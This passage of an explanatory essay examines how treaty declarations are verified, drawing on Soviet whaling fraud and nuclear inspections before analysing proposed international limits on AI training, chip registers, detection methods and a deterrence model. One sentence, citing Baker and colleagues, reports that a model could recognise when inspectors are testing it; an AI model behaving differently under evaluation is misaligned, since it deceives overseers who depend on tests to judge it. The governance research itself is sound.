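From 1948 the Soviet Union falsified these reports on a huge scale. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014), used formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers to reconstruct the true catch. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and failed to report 178,726 of them, about a third. The falsification was worst in the Antarctic:

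| Antarctic catch, 1946–86 | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 |
| Minke whales | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

Soviet officials reported more fin whales than the fleets had killed, perhaps so that the number of whales would match the amount of oil and meat. In the North Pacific they reported female sperm whales as males. The commission concluded that whalers were killing too many males and lowered the minimum legal length to encourage them to take smaller whales. These were mostly female, and the Soviet fleets had already depleted the females.

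The Soviet planning system rewarded this behaviour. Whalers who met their production targets earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary, and officials often raised targets to match the previous year's catch. Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets, but they worked mainly to help meet the targets and routinely ignored illegal catches, according to *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011). A 1966 inspectors' report recorded that 73% of one fleet's catch had broken the rules and that the fleet had still missed its target.

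Other whaling countries had plenty of reasons to suspect the Soviet Union. By 1961 it was operating four Antarctic fleets to catch a quota that two could easily have taken. Humpback numbers off eastern Australia collapsed within a few years. Three scientists who assessed whale stocks for the commission found the Soviet data so erratic that they left most of it out. A Soviet captain, Alexei Solyanik, told one of them, Sidney Holt, not to waste too much time trying to make sense of the data.

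Two whale tags also directly contradicted Soviet reports. Scientists had fired numbered metal tags into humpbacks to track their movements. Soviet fleets returned two of them and reported finding one in a sperm whale and the other in a fin whale. A 1965 article pointed this out without naming the country, and nobody investigated. The tags could prove only two wrong entries, which the Soviet government might have blamed on a careless crew. Proving more would have required an independent observer on the ships.

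The commission had no procedure for one country to report another's violations, so each member reported its own. Members also feared that the Soviet Union would leave the treaty if they accused it, so they complained in the corridors but not in formal meetings. They were more willing to accuse outsiders. In the 1950s Japan presented documents proving illegal catches by a fleet that belonged to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis and operated outside the commission.

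Norway first proposed international observers in 1954, but the scheme began only in 1972. The Soviet delegation delayed it for years, often with Japan's help. The delegation refused to discuss observers until countries that had left the treaty returned, then wanted the national quotas renegotiated first, and at one point demanded that observers on Soviet ships come only from communist countries.

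The most telling evidence about deterrence is a secret Soviet report, written around 1961, on what would happen if observers boarded the country's whaling ships. It estimated that 60% of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken against the rules, and predicted that observers would end all of these kills. The people falsifying the catch reports therefore expected independent checking to stop them from breaking the rules.

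They were mostly right. Large-scale illegal catches ended after 1972, although the badly depleted whale stocks must have contributed. Some falsification continued because the Soviet Union and Japan supplied the observers for each other's ships. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that Japanese observers knew of at least some illegal catches, at a time when Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. The full deception became public only in 1994.

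Discrepancies surfaced repeatedly, so *d* in the model was not especially low. But the duty to declare deterred almost nothing, because nobody had the authority to follow up the discrepancies (so *f* was close to zero) and the other members would not even make the accusation (so *Lf* was close to zero).

### When openness is dangerous

A state may also have an honest reason to keep its declarations vague. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring good enough to verify an agreement can also help an enemy attack the monitored state.

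In the model, one state could arm itself secretly, and another offers it a better settlement of their disputes if it doesn't. The first state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, which may include inspections, overflights and its own reports. More openness makes secret arming easier to detect, but it may also reveal where the state's bases are or how weak its army is, which improves the other side's prospects in a war.

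A deal then has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must be thorough enough that secret arming is not worthwhile, but not so revealing that the other side would do better by attacking or building up its own forces. If the first condition requires more openness than the second allows, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that if openness carried no military risk, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

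Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, partly because factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers. Britain objected to inspections because they would have revealed that its military stocks were dangerously low. An honest declaration would have revealed the same weakness.

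The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with medium-range missiles in the early 1980s. American negotiators proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided their own country could not accept them. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. For example, a sensor could identify a banned missile as it left a Soviet missile factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

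Coe and Vaynman apply the same reasoning to Iraq. The organisation that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting either would have exposed his security arrangements while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq had reason to fear this, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether inspectors' requests would endanger the regime, and almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to such sites.

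This explains the blocked visits better than it explains the false declarations. Iraq could have declared its growth media honestly without revealing where Saddam slept. Coe and Vaynman also go beyond their evidence in concluding that the war would have been avoided if inspections had posed no danger to the regime. This conclusion assumes that the United States would have left Saddam in power once it was sure he had disarmed, which is doubtful because a 1998 US law supported his removal.

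Still, the argument shows that the simple model is incomplete, because it lets a government choose only between honesty and cheating. A government that fears attack can also refuse to join, in which case the duty doesn't apply to it, or join and omit from its declaration a site that has nothing to do with the poison, such as a bunker it wants to keep off an enemy's maps. Because governments may omit such sites out of fear, a false declaration is weaker evidence of the forbidden act. A larger penalty for false declarations might discourage these omissions, but it would also give the same governments another reason not to join.

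A neutral body can reduce the danger by collecting the sensitive details and telling the other parties only whether the state is complying. But the state has to trust that body to be impartial and to keep the state's secrets. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams in Iraq, so governments have some reason to hesitate before trusting such a body.

### After detection

Proof of a false declaration deters cheating only if consequences follow. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem when most of the debate was about how to detect violations. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) examined the likelihood that the risk of detection will deter a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He posed the question again the following year in a better-known *Foreign Affairs* article,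 "After Detection—What?"

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) sets out the argument of Iklé's 1961 article. Iklé distinguished between measures that restore the military balance and measures that punish the violator. If a state cheats and its rivals respond only by catching up, the cheat's view, as Iklé summed it up, is "heads you lose, tails we're even". The state is ahead if its rivals never notice, and if they do notice, it is back where it would have been without the treaty.

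The formula from inspection games leads to the same conclusion. If the penalty *b* is zero, the chance of detection needed to deter a state is *g* / *g*, or 100%. Forcing a government to close a secret workshop therefore deters it from building one only through the money it would waste. The restorative response to a false declaration is to demand a corrected one, and the government loses even less by complying.

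Iklé doubted that governments would do much more than this. He expected economic sanctions to affect cautious violators more than reckless ones, and thought the injured country might not want to endanger other policies to punish an evasion that had already succeeded. He also considered world opinion weak because people forget quickly. A government tempted to cheat can anticipate all of this. If the sanctions due for a false declaration would cause the state a loss of 40, but governments impose them only one time in eight, the state's expected loss is 5. That is the weak penalty that barely changed the result in the poison example. The slow response to Iran is a recent example of weak enforcement.

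Roberts is somewhat more hopeful. By 2001 arms control had inspectorates, regular review conferences and a recognised role for the Security Council, most of which Iklé had not foreseen. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, said sanctions played an important part in moving its leaders towards the decisions Washington wanted. But North Korea later tested nuclear weapons, so any gains from the pressure did not last.

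Roberts also notes that many treaty members have little at stake in any one violation. Middle Eastern states showed limited interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance with the NPT, and East Asian states showed little interest in doing the same with Iraq. Governments that don't feel threatened may prefer to dispute the evidence, especially if the United States supplied it. A provably false declaration makes the evidence harder to dispute, because half of it is the state's own document. But it doesn't make distant governments feel more threatened, and an item missing from a declaration may alarm them less than a weapon would.

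Punishment also hurts the countries that impose it. Iklé thought they had to show that they would make a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race. The whaling countries faced a much smaller risk, that the Soviet Union would leave the commission, and even that kept them from formally accusing it.

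## Declaring AI training: what would be reported and what could contradict it

No treaty yet limits the training of AI models. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). This falls far short of telling each other about chips or training runs. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore how far the two countries could check each other's commitments on AI safety. An international duty to declare AI training exists only in proposals, and engineers have yet to build many of the tools for checking such declarations.

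*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out one proposal as a full draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. The treaty would restrict training runs, the computation that produces a model. It measures them in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned, and runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. For comparison, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

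### Why a forbidden run is hard to prove

During training, chips process a huge body of data and adjust the numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. The result is a file, which its owner can copy to another building or delete. The chips then run other jobs. Training leaves no residue for inspectors to swab, whereas the uranium at Turquzabad did.

The chips used for training also do permitted work, such as answering users' questions with a finished model. Inspectors might try to distinguish the two by measuring a data centre's power draw or the data moving between its chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a government could disguise training in many such measurements, for example by running it 20% more slowly so that it looks like ordinary use.

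Testing the AI products that companies sell would not settle whether a declaration is true either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can keep a model secret or recognise when inspectors are testing it, and that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal its whole training history. If the limit were set in FLOP, inspectors would also have to add up weeks of activity and show that it all belonged to one run, because ten smaller runs might each be legal.

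Chips are much easier to track. They are expensive, they can carry serial numbers, and a large training run needs thousands of them. Baker and colleagues find that data and algorithms are harder to track because they take up little space, and electricity because it has too many other uses. Most proposals therefore begin with a list of chips.

### What states would declare

The main contents of a declaration would be these:

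| Subject | What the state would report | What would make the report false |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and clusters | Location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and how they connect | A cluster is missing, or listed chips are somewhere else |
| Movements | Planned transfers, and the destruction of broken chips | Chips leave without notice |
| Large training runs | Code, data and estimated FLOP, before the run starts | The run was larger than reported or used other data |
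| Other large uses of chips | What the chips did, with supporting records | The chips were training a model instead |
| Required tests | Results of safety tests on a particular model | The developer tested a different model |

The first three rows follow the draft by Scher and colleagues. A state would have to submit its register of chips within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction, so a state could not explain a gap by saying that some chips had failed.

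The register would cover any cluster (a group of connected AI chips) with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would have to report anything. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster just small enough to go unreported would therefore be a poor tool for breaking the ban.

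The 120 days are four times the 30 that the IAEA allows, and a government could use them to move chips out of sight. Scher and colleagues consider staggered deadlines, with 10 days for data centres of more than 100,000 H100s and another 30 for those above 10,000, but worry that this might give states more chances to hide the smaller data centres.

The lower rows of the table come from Baker and colleagues, who propose that organisations declare how they use large clusters as well as what they own. These reports would include model weights and code, which are among a company's most valuable secrets, so inspectors would examine them on secured computers that release little more than a verdict. The clusters' locations are less sensitive, though an enemy could use them to choose targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear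 bases were, but Iran's recent arguments suggest that some governments would object to sharing such information.

### When a company deceives its government

A government knows only what the company training a model tells it about the run. Scher and colleagues nevertheless make the state responsible for reporting every large run in its jurisdiction, whoever conducts it. The government would therefore sign the declaration, as governments do under nuclear safeguards. It could also require the company to sign a report under domestic law, and prosecute the company if that report was false.

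Suppose a developer rents 5,000 chips and says it is running weather simulations, but trains a model above the limit. If its government believes the claim and declares it, the state has made a false declaration, although no official lied. Under the draft, a government that discovers such a run must report and halt it.

Baker and colleagues suggest using these reports to decide who is to blame. A government can usually detect a violation on its own territory sooner than foreign inspectors can. If the government reports a company's violation, the company is probably the only culprit, but if the government says nothing, it may be complicit. The same reasoning applies to a cloud provider and the customer who rents its chips.

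This test can err in both directions. A government with a weak regulator may stay silent because it doesn't know what the company did, which was Carlson's explanation for some nuclear omissions. A complicit government could report the company to protect itself once it learned that inspectors were close. Inspectors would need to know when the government found out, and whether it reported the company before or after they began asking questions.

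### Checking what declared chips did

Baker and colleagues start from the IAEA's two tests, correctness and completeness, and divide the inspectors' work into four checks:

- The declared uses of AI chips are as claimed.
- The declared models, data and code obey the rules.
- Known data centres have no large undeclared use.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large hidden collection of chips.

If all four checks hold, there has been no large violation, unless it was made up of smaller ones spread across several checks. A cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch a violation 90% of the time under three of the checks and 20% under the fourth, they would catch a careful cheat only about 20% of the time.

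Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors pick a random stretch between two copies, load the earlier one onto computers they trust, and run the declared code on the declared data. The result should match the later copy, but perhaps not exactly, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to allow some tolerance. A forger may be able to exploit that tolerance to invent copies that pass, a problem researchers have not fully solved. The method also needs a small cluster that both sides trust, where inspectors control the machines and the state controls what information leaves the room.

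Network records offer another check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a time-stamped hash of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. A hash is a short code computed from the data, which in practice nobody can reproduce from different data. If inspectors later question a declared job, the operator has to show that the job matches the recorded hashes, which the operator cannot change afterwards.

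Test results need a similar safeguard, because a developer could submit a harmless model for testing and release another. Scher and Thiergart suggest confirming that the weights and code under test match those in use.

### Looking for undeclared use of known chips

An operator might describe every declared job honestly but leave another job off the declaration. Inspectors could detect this by comparing the work the chips could have done with the work declared. Signs of a hidden job include declared jobs that run more slowly than they should and chips that draw more power than those jobs need.

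Like the plutonium balance, this comparison has a margin of error. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (roughly the speed of an H100) but running at 40% of that in practice. If inspectors can account for only 95% of the work, the remaining 5% equals the output of 5,000 chips. Over 90 days, that output would total 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 16 times the limit in the draft treaty.

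Baker and colleagues acknowledge that external sensors suit agreements in which a small undeclared share is not a major concern. Their methods are meant to detect violations that use thousands of chips for several months. The draft treaty would require more precision, because 1,000 chips at the same speed would exceed its limit in 29 days.

Operators can also hide extra chips inside a declared building. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists several ways: placing them in plain sight among declared servers, keeping them in a secret room, or moving them during an inspection to an area that inspectors will not visit again. Inspectors could respond with cameras, serial-number checks and visits during construction. All of these require access to the building, and therefore the state's cooperation.

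### Finding hidden chips

The proposals disagree most about how well inspectors could find a secret data centre. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory, since there are tens of thousands of data centres, most of them probably without AI chips, and operators can increasingly spread one training run over several sites. Lost chips are also hard to find because they look like any other computer equipment from a distance.

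Chip suppliers' records could contradict a false declaration. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. A state that buys from these suppliers does not control their records, just as Iraq did not control the records of the companies that sold it growth media. But China increasingly makes its own AI chips, so inspectors checking a Chinese declaration might have to rely on records that the Chinese government could alter.

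Even outsiders can trace who owns much of the world's stock of AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. However, Epoch AI had located data centres holding only about 15% of the chips, though it had looked just for large sites.

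Koopmanschap and Barten then ask how small a data centre can be before it disappears among ordinary buildings:

- One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres.
- One with 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels.
- One with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

In a test they cite, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. This is only one test, and intelligence agencies may do better. The result also assumes that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice if a government disguised it. Scher and colleagues were more optimistic the year before, judging that intelligence services could probably locate data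 centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using infrared images, which could reveal the heat from a disguised building.

Small secret sites might matter even if they can't train a leading model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a government could develop forbidden methods on a small hidden cluster and then use them for training on its large declared clusters. Inspectors who review the code on the declared clusters might catch the methods being used there, but they would not see the hidden research that produced them.

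Chips could also help verify their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby, although a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that this method would take two to four years to develop. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still classes it as novel, and classes on-site inspection as established but invasive.

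### What is ready now

The main sources of evidence differ widely in how soon inspectors could use them:

| Evidence | What it could contradict | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and production records | The number of chips | Usable now, and a central register could take less than a year | Nobody has tracked all existing chips |
| Power use | A claim that a site is small or idle | Utility records exist, but precise sensors need research | Factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power |
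| Network records | An account of what the chips did | In development, and the strongest versions need new hardware | They cover only known sites |
| Records kept by the chips themselves | An account of what the chips did | Limited versions exist | A capable government could probably tamper with them |
| Satellite images | A list of large data centres | Usable now | They don't show what the chips are doing |
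| Staff reports and interviews | Any part of the declaration | Usable now | Employees may be loyal or afraid |
| Intelligence | Any part of the declaration | Usable now | Other governments may be unable to check it |

Staff reports are a low-tech but valuable check on declarations, because many people work on a large model. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with work on GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of those who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in private, what their employer has declared about their own work. An engineer might not know whether a training run broke a treaty, but would know whether the declaration described their job correctly. Such programmes will become less effective as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people need to know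 about a run.

Intelligence agencies would add their own evidence. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on tamper-resistant AI hardware, expect national agencies to look for violations and report them to an international body, as they do with nuclear programmes. That body would need to check their reports, because many tips about Iraq led nowhere.

### When the evidence is unclear

For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly burdensome responses. Nuclear inspectors already use the first two, a request for clarification and a focused investigation. A permanent commission of experts from both sides could handle the requests. The burden of an investigation gives an honest operator a reason to keep good records.

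If doubts remained, inspectors could ask for more intrusive access. A test that normally returns only "yes" or "no" might reveal more detail, and people might read code that only automated programs had examined. This could expose trade secrets, so inspectors would start with the state's own employees.

In an emergency, they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. A pause would be very expensive for a country that relies on AI services, and it would not affect chips at a site inspectors had not found.

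The final option is to impose a partial penalty without conclusive proof. This would discourage a state from committing a string of small violations, each too ambiguous to prove. But it would also punish some honest states, and the earlier example of 1,000 imaginary states shows how many that could be if cheating is rare.

A state might refuse to cooperate at any of these steps. Baker and colleagues note in a footnote that inspectors could presume that a refusal indicates a real violation, and that a treaty could define refusal as a procedural violation in itself. The nuclear cases support writing this rule into a treaty, because the findings against North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2025 both rested on failures to cooperate. The draft treaty goes further for training runs. A developer that doesn't give inspectors enough access to its data can be denied permission to start, without inspectors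 having to prove anything.

### Twelve thousand missing chips

Suppose suppliers' records show that they delivered 100,000 AI chips to a country, and its register lists 88,000. With no earlier stock and no recorded removals, 12,000 are unaccounted for. If each can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40% of that speed, then in 90 days they could perform

> 12,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

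where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. This is 37 times the limit in the draft treaty. Working together, the missing chips could pass the limit in about two and a half days.

If the suppliers' figures are right, and the chips are still in the country in clusters that the duty covers, the register is incomplete. Inspectors can establish that much without knowing what the chips have been doing. But the state may have an innocent explanation, and whether it excuses the gap depends partly on timing:

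| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | If it happened before the duty began | If it happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers scrapped broken chips | Receipts and destruction certificates | No omission | A breach, unless the treaty body certified the destruction |
| The owner resold chips abroad | Export papers, and the chips at the buyer's site | No omission | A breach, unless the treaty body approved the transfer |
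| The supplier counted replacement chips as new deliveries | Records of returned chips | No omission | No omission |
| Owners keep chips in unconnected sets of 16 or fewer | Visits to a sample of owners | No omission | No omission |

The last explanation is plausible for a few hundred chips but hard to believe for all 12,000, which would have to be in 750 separate sets. After the treaty takes effect, some other excuses amount to admitting a different breach. For example, a government that says it sold the chips last month has to explain why it gave no notice.

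Usually several explanations will each cover part of the gap. Suppose the state proves that owners resold 5,000 chips and scrapped 3,000 before the treaty began, and that the supplier counted 1,500 twice. That still leaves 2,500 chips unexplained, which could perform 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, almost eight times the limit. About 320 chips could reach the limit in that time, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the original delivery to rule out such a run from the inventory alone.

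None of this shows that anyone trained a model. The chips might be in storage until power is available, or running existing models for customers in a data centre that was left off the declaration by mistake. A large training run would also need suitable data, skilled staff and fast links between the chips. The figure of 3.7 × 10²⁵, like Albright's estimate of North Korea's plutonium, measures what the state could have done.

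The inspectors would next look for the chips. All 12,000 in one building would draw about 12 megawatts, just above the level needed for satellite searches to work well. If the chips were split among a dozen buildings, each building would draw about 1 megawatt for them, and inspectors would have to depend on staff, electricity records or intelligence.

Inspectors would find it much easier to check the 88,000 chips on the register. If 320 of them were somewhere else, checking about 820 serial numbers at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. A cheat would therefore do better to leave chips off the register than to list chips that aren't there. Inspectors can't draw a random sample from chips that the state never listed, but suppliers can give them the serial number of every chip delivered. If inspectors found one of those numbers on a chip running in an unlisted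 data centre, the state could no longer say that this chip had been scrapped, sold abroad or counted twice.

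## Would undeclared AI training become riskier?

A government planning a secret training run would weigh what it hoped to gain against the risk that inspectors would prove its chip register false. The formula for the secret poison workshop also applies to this comparison, although for AI almost every number in it is a guess.

### Putting numbers on a secret run

The formula takes *d*, the chance that evidence of the run reaches inspectors, and multiplies it by the average penalty that follows.

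| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d*, chance that a discrepancy surfaces | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Guess: small sites are easy to hide and huge ones are not |
| *s*, chance that the evidence proves forbidden training | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Guess: training leaves no residue, but a witness might bring records |
| *f*, chance that it proves at least a false declaration | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | Guess: one listed chip at an unlisted site would be nearly conclusive |
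| *Ls*, penalty for forbidden training | 100 | 100 | 100 | Sets the scale |
| *Lf*, penalty for the false declaration alone | 5 | 20 | 60 | Guess: the whaling and nuclear cases point to the low end |

Koopmanschap and Barten grade detection methods by the size of site each could find, but they give no probabilities that could replace the guesses for *d*. At the middle values, the expected penalty is

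> 0.4 × [0.2 × 100 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 20] = 12.8

With a ban but no duty to declare, it would be 0.4 × 20 = 8. In the next table, one input changes at a time and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input changed | Expected penalty at its low value | Expected penalty at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | 3.2 | 25.6 |
| *s* | 8.0 | 22.4 |
| *Lf* | 9.2 | 22.4 |
| *f* | 10.4 | 14.0 |
| All four together | 0.7 | 61.6 |

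The chance that a discrepancy surfaces (*d*) affects the expected penalty most. This ranking depends partly on how wide the guessed ranges are. But whatever the guesses, doubling *d* doubles the whole expected penalty, while doubling the penalty for a false declaration (*Lf*) doubles only the part that comes from false declarations. From the middle values, doubling *d* raises the total to 25.6 and doubling *Lf* raises it to 17.6. *Lf* would have to rise from 20 to about 73 to match the effect of doubling *d*.

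As in the poison example, a duty to declare may itself raise *d*. Suppose *d* would be 0.2 without a register. The ban alone would carry an expected penalty of 4, and adding the duty would more than triple it, to 12.8. Even with the weakest penalty for false reports, the total would be 9.2, and most of the increase from 4 would come from better detection.

On these numbers, a government that values the run at 10 would probably not go ahead with it, but one that values it at 50 would, unless nearly every input were at its high end.

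### The limit decides how much there is to hide

The value of *d* depends heavily on the limit a treaty sets. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them ban training above a set size: 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in two. The table shows what a cheat would need to cross each limit in 90 days, assuming chips like the H100 running at 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

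| Limit | Chips needed | Power | What inspectors would have to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 320 | 0.3 megawatts | Equipment that fits in four shipping containers |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3,200 | 3 megawatts | A building that satellite searches may miss |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 320,000 | 320 megawatts | Over three times as many chips as a site that would already be difficult to hide |

A high limit is much easier to police, but it allows more powerful models. A cheat can cross a low limit with equipment that nobody is likely to notice, though a run just over the limit may bring little benefit. At 10²⁴ FLOP, such a run would use about a quarter of the computation that went into DeepSeek-R1. A government that wanted a large advantage would probably need a much larger project.

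Few governments could build such a project without buying chips, finding power and hiring people, all of which leave records or witnesses. Small sites are hard to identify from their electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw over 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary commercial customers have similar loads. The estimate for data centres above 10 megawatts is 335 to 1,325, few enough for analysts to examine individually, though it probably misses some.

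### What a witness has to know

A duty to declare makes the witness's job simpler. A technician who installs chips in a building only has to know that it isn't on the list, not how large the training run is.

Suppose each person on a project has a 0.2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 300 people, about as many as OpenAI credited for GPT-4, the chance that at least one reports it is

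> 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

With 1,000 people it is 86%, and with 30, perhaps because AI systems do most of the work, it is 6%.

However, people rarely decide independently whether to report a violation. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A government can choose loyal staff, watch their families and keep most staff from learning what it has declared. Whole crews took part in illegal Soviet whaling, yet the full deception became public only in 1994. Publishing the list of declared sites would help more potential witnesses recognise a lie, but some governments would refuse for fear that the sites would be attacked.

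### Smaller sites and cheaper training

A government could split a training run among many small data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to do this under a ban, and they think several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. Inspectors may therefore have to monitor quite small sites.

But each extra site is another omission that inspectors might discover. If they have a 50% chance of finding one large site and a 10% chance of finding each of ten small ones, splitting the project raises their chance of finding at least one site to 65%. Splitting it ten ways lowers the risk of discovery only if the chance of finding each small site is below about 7%, which may well be the case for sites with fewer than 1,000 chips.

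Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 declared chips. The group could still be used to answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a training run elsewhere. The limit would not affect chips at hidden sites.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could hide clusters under the sea. Underwater data centres exist, but it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale that leading models require.

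The decline in the computation needed for training is a more serious problem for a treaty. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, which is a guess but close to past estimates for language models. If reaching that ability now takes 320 chips running for 90 days, it would take about 36 chips for the same 90 days after two years, and about 12 after three. The draft treaty's registration threshold is 16 chips, so the state would no longer have to register the cluster.

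Lowering the limit each year would keep the ability illegal but would not make the small clusters easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail before the monitoring of known data centres or new chips. Their best answer is to track every new chip from the factory, so that inspectors have to search for hidden ones only when the treaty begins. A cheat's hidden stock could not then grow, and its chips would gradually break down.

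That first search might still miss a lot. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace most of the 4.5 million leading AI chips that nobody has yet linked to a company, leaving about a million. The largest hidden cluster could therefore have roughly a million chips at most, and few governments could gather that many in secret. If one did, it could exceed even the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in about a month.

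### When the prize is worth more than the penalty

Some governments may believe that an advanced enough model would give them a lasting military or economic lead. If they value a training run at several hundred on the same scale, no combination of values in the table would deter them. Sanctions would also be less of a deterrent to a government that expected the model to help it withstand them.

This objection applies to the ban as much as to the duty to declare. A government with such expectations could also refuse to join the treaty or leave it openly. The duty is more likely to influence governments that are less sure. A secret run can fail, a hidden team has less help than an open one, and rivals who discover the project may start their own. Even if penalties cannot deter a government, its declaration can still help others discover the run early enough to react.

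### Ninety days against six years

A formal finding may come long after the training has finished. The nuclear cases suggest how long:

| Case | From | To the finding of non-compliance | Consecutive 90-day runs that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Initial report, May 1992 | April 1993 | 3 |
| Iran, first case | First samples, spring 2003 | September 2005 | 10 |
| Iran, second case | First samples, February 2019 | June 2025 | 25 |

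A slow finding of breach can still be useful against a nuclear programme, because building enrichment plants and producing nuclear material usually takes years. Inspectors can also seal or remove uranium. But nobody could be sure that a state had given up every copy of a finished AI model.

The government's average profit from cheating depends on when inspectors prove the breach. With the formula's middle values, they have a 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% chance of proving at least a false declaration. If the proof always comes in time to stop the run, a government that values the model at 20 makes an average profit of 0.68 × 20 − 12.8 = 0.8, so it has almost no reason to cheat. If the proof comes only after the model exists, the government keeps the model even when it is caught, and its average profit is 20 − 12.8 = 7.2.

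A register of chips can make up some of this time. A state has to buy chips and prepare a building well before it trains anything, and under the draft treaty an unregistered cluster is a breach once the registration deadline has passed. Inspectors could therefore prove a breach before the training run begins. They would have much less warning if the chips were already installed and running permitted work when the treaty took effect.

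A country that refused to explain a gap could also face an emergency pause at declared clusters right away, before any formal finding. Iran gave partial answers for years with few immediate consequences.

### Europe's duty to notify

The European Union's AI Act already requires a company to notify the European Commission when it has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general-purpose model, because the law presumes that such a model could pose "systemic risk". *Article 52* gives the company two weeks from the day it crosses the threshold or learns that it will.

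Under the second trigger, the duty can begin before training ends. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, companies allocate computing power well in advance, so they can tell that a model will cross the threshold. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the company has the burden of rebutting the presumption. In its notification, a company can argue that the model is less capable than its computation suggests, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can designate a model that nobody reported, so staying silent doesn't exempt a company from the rules.

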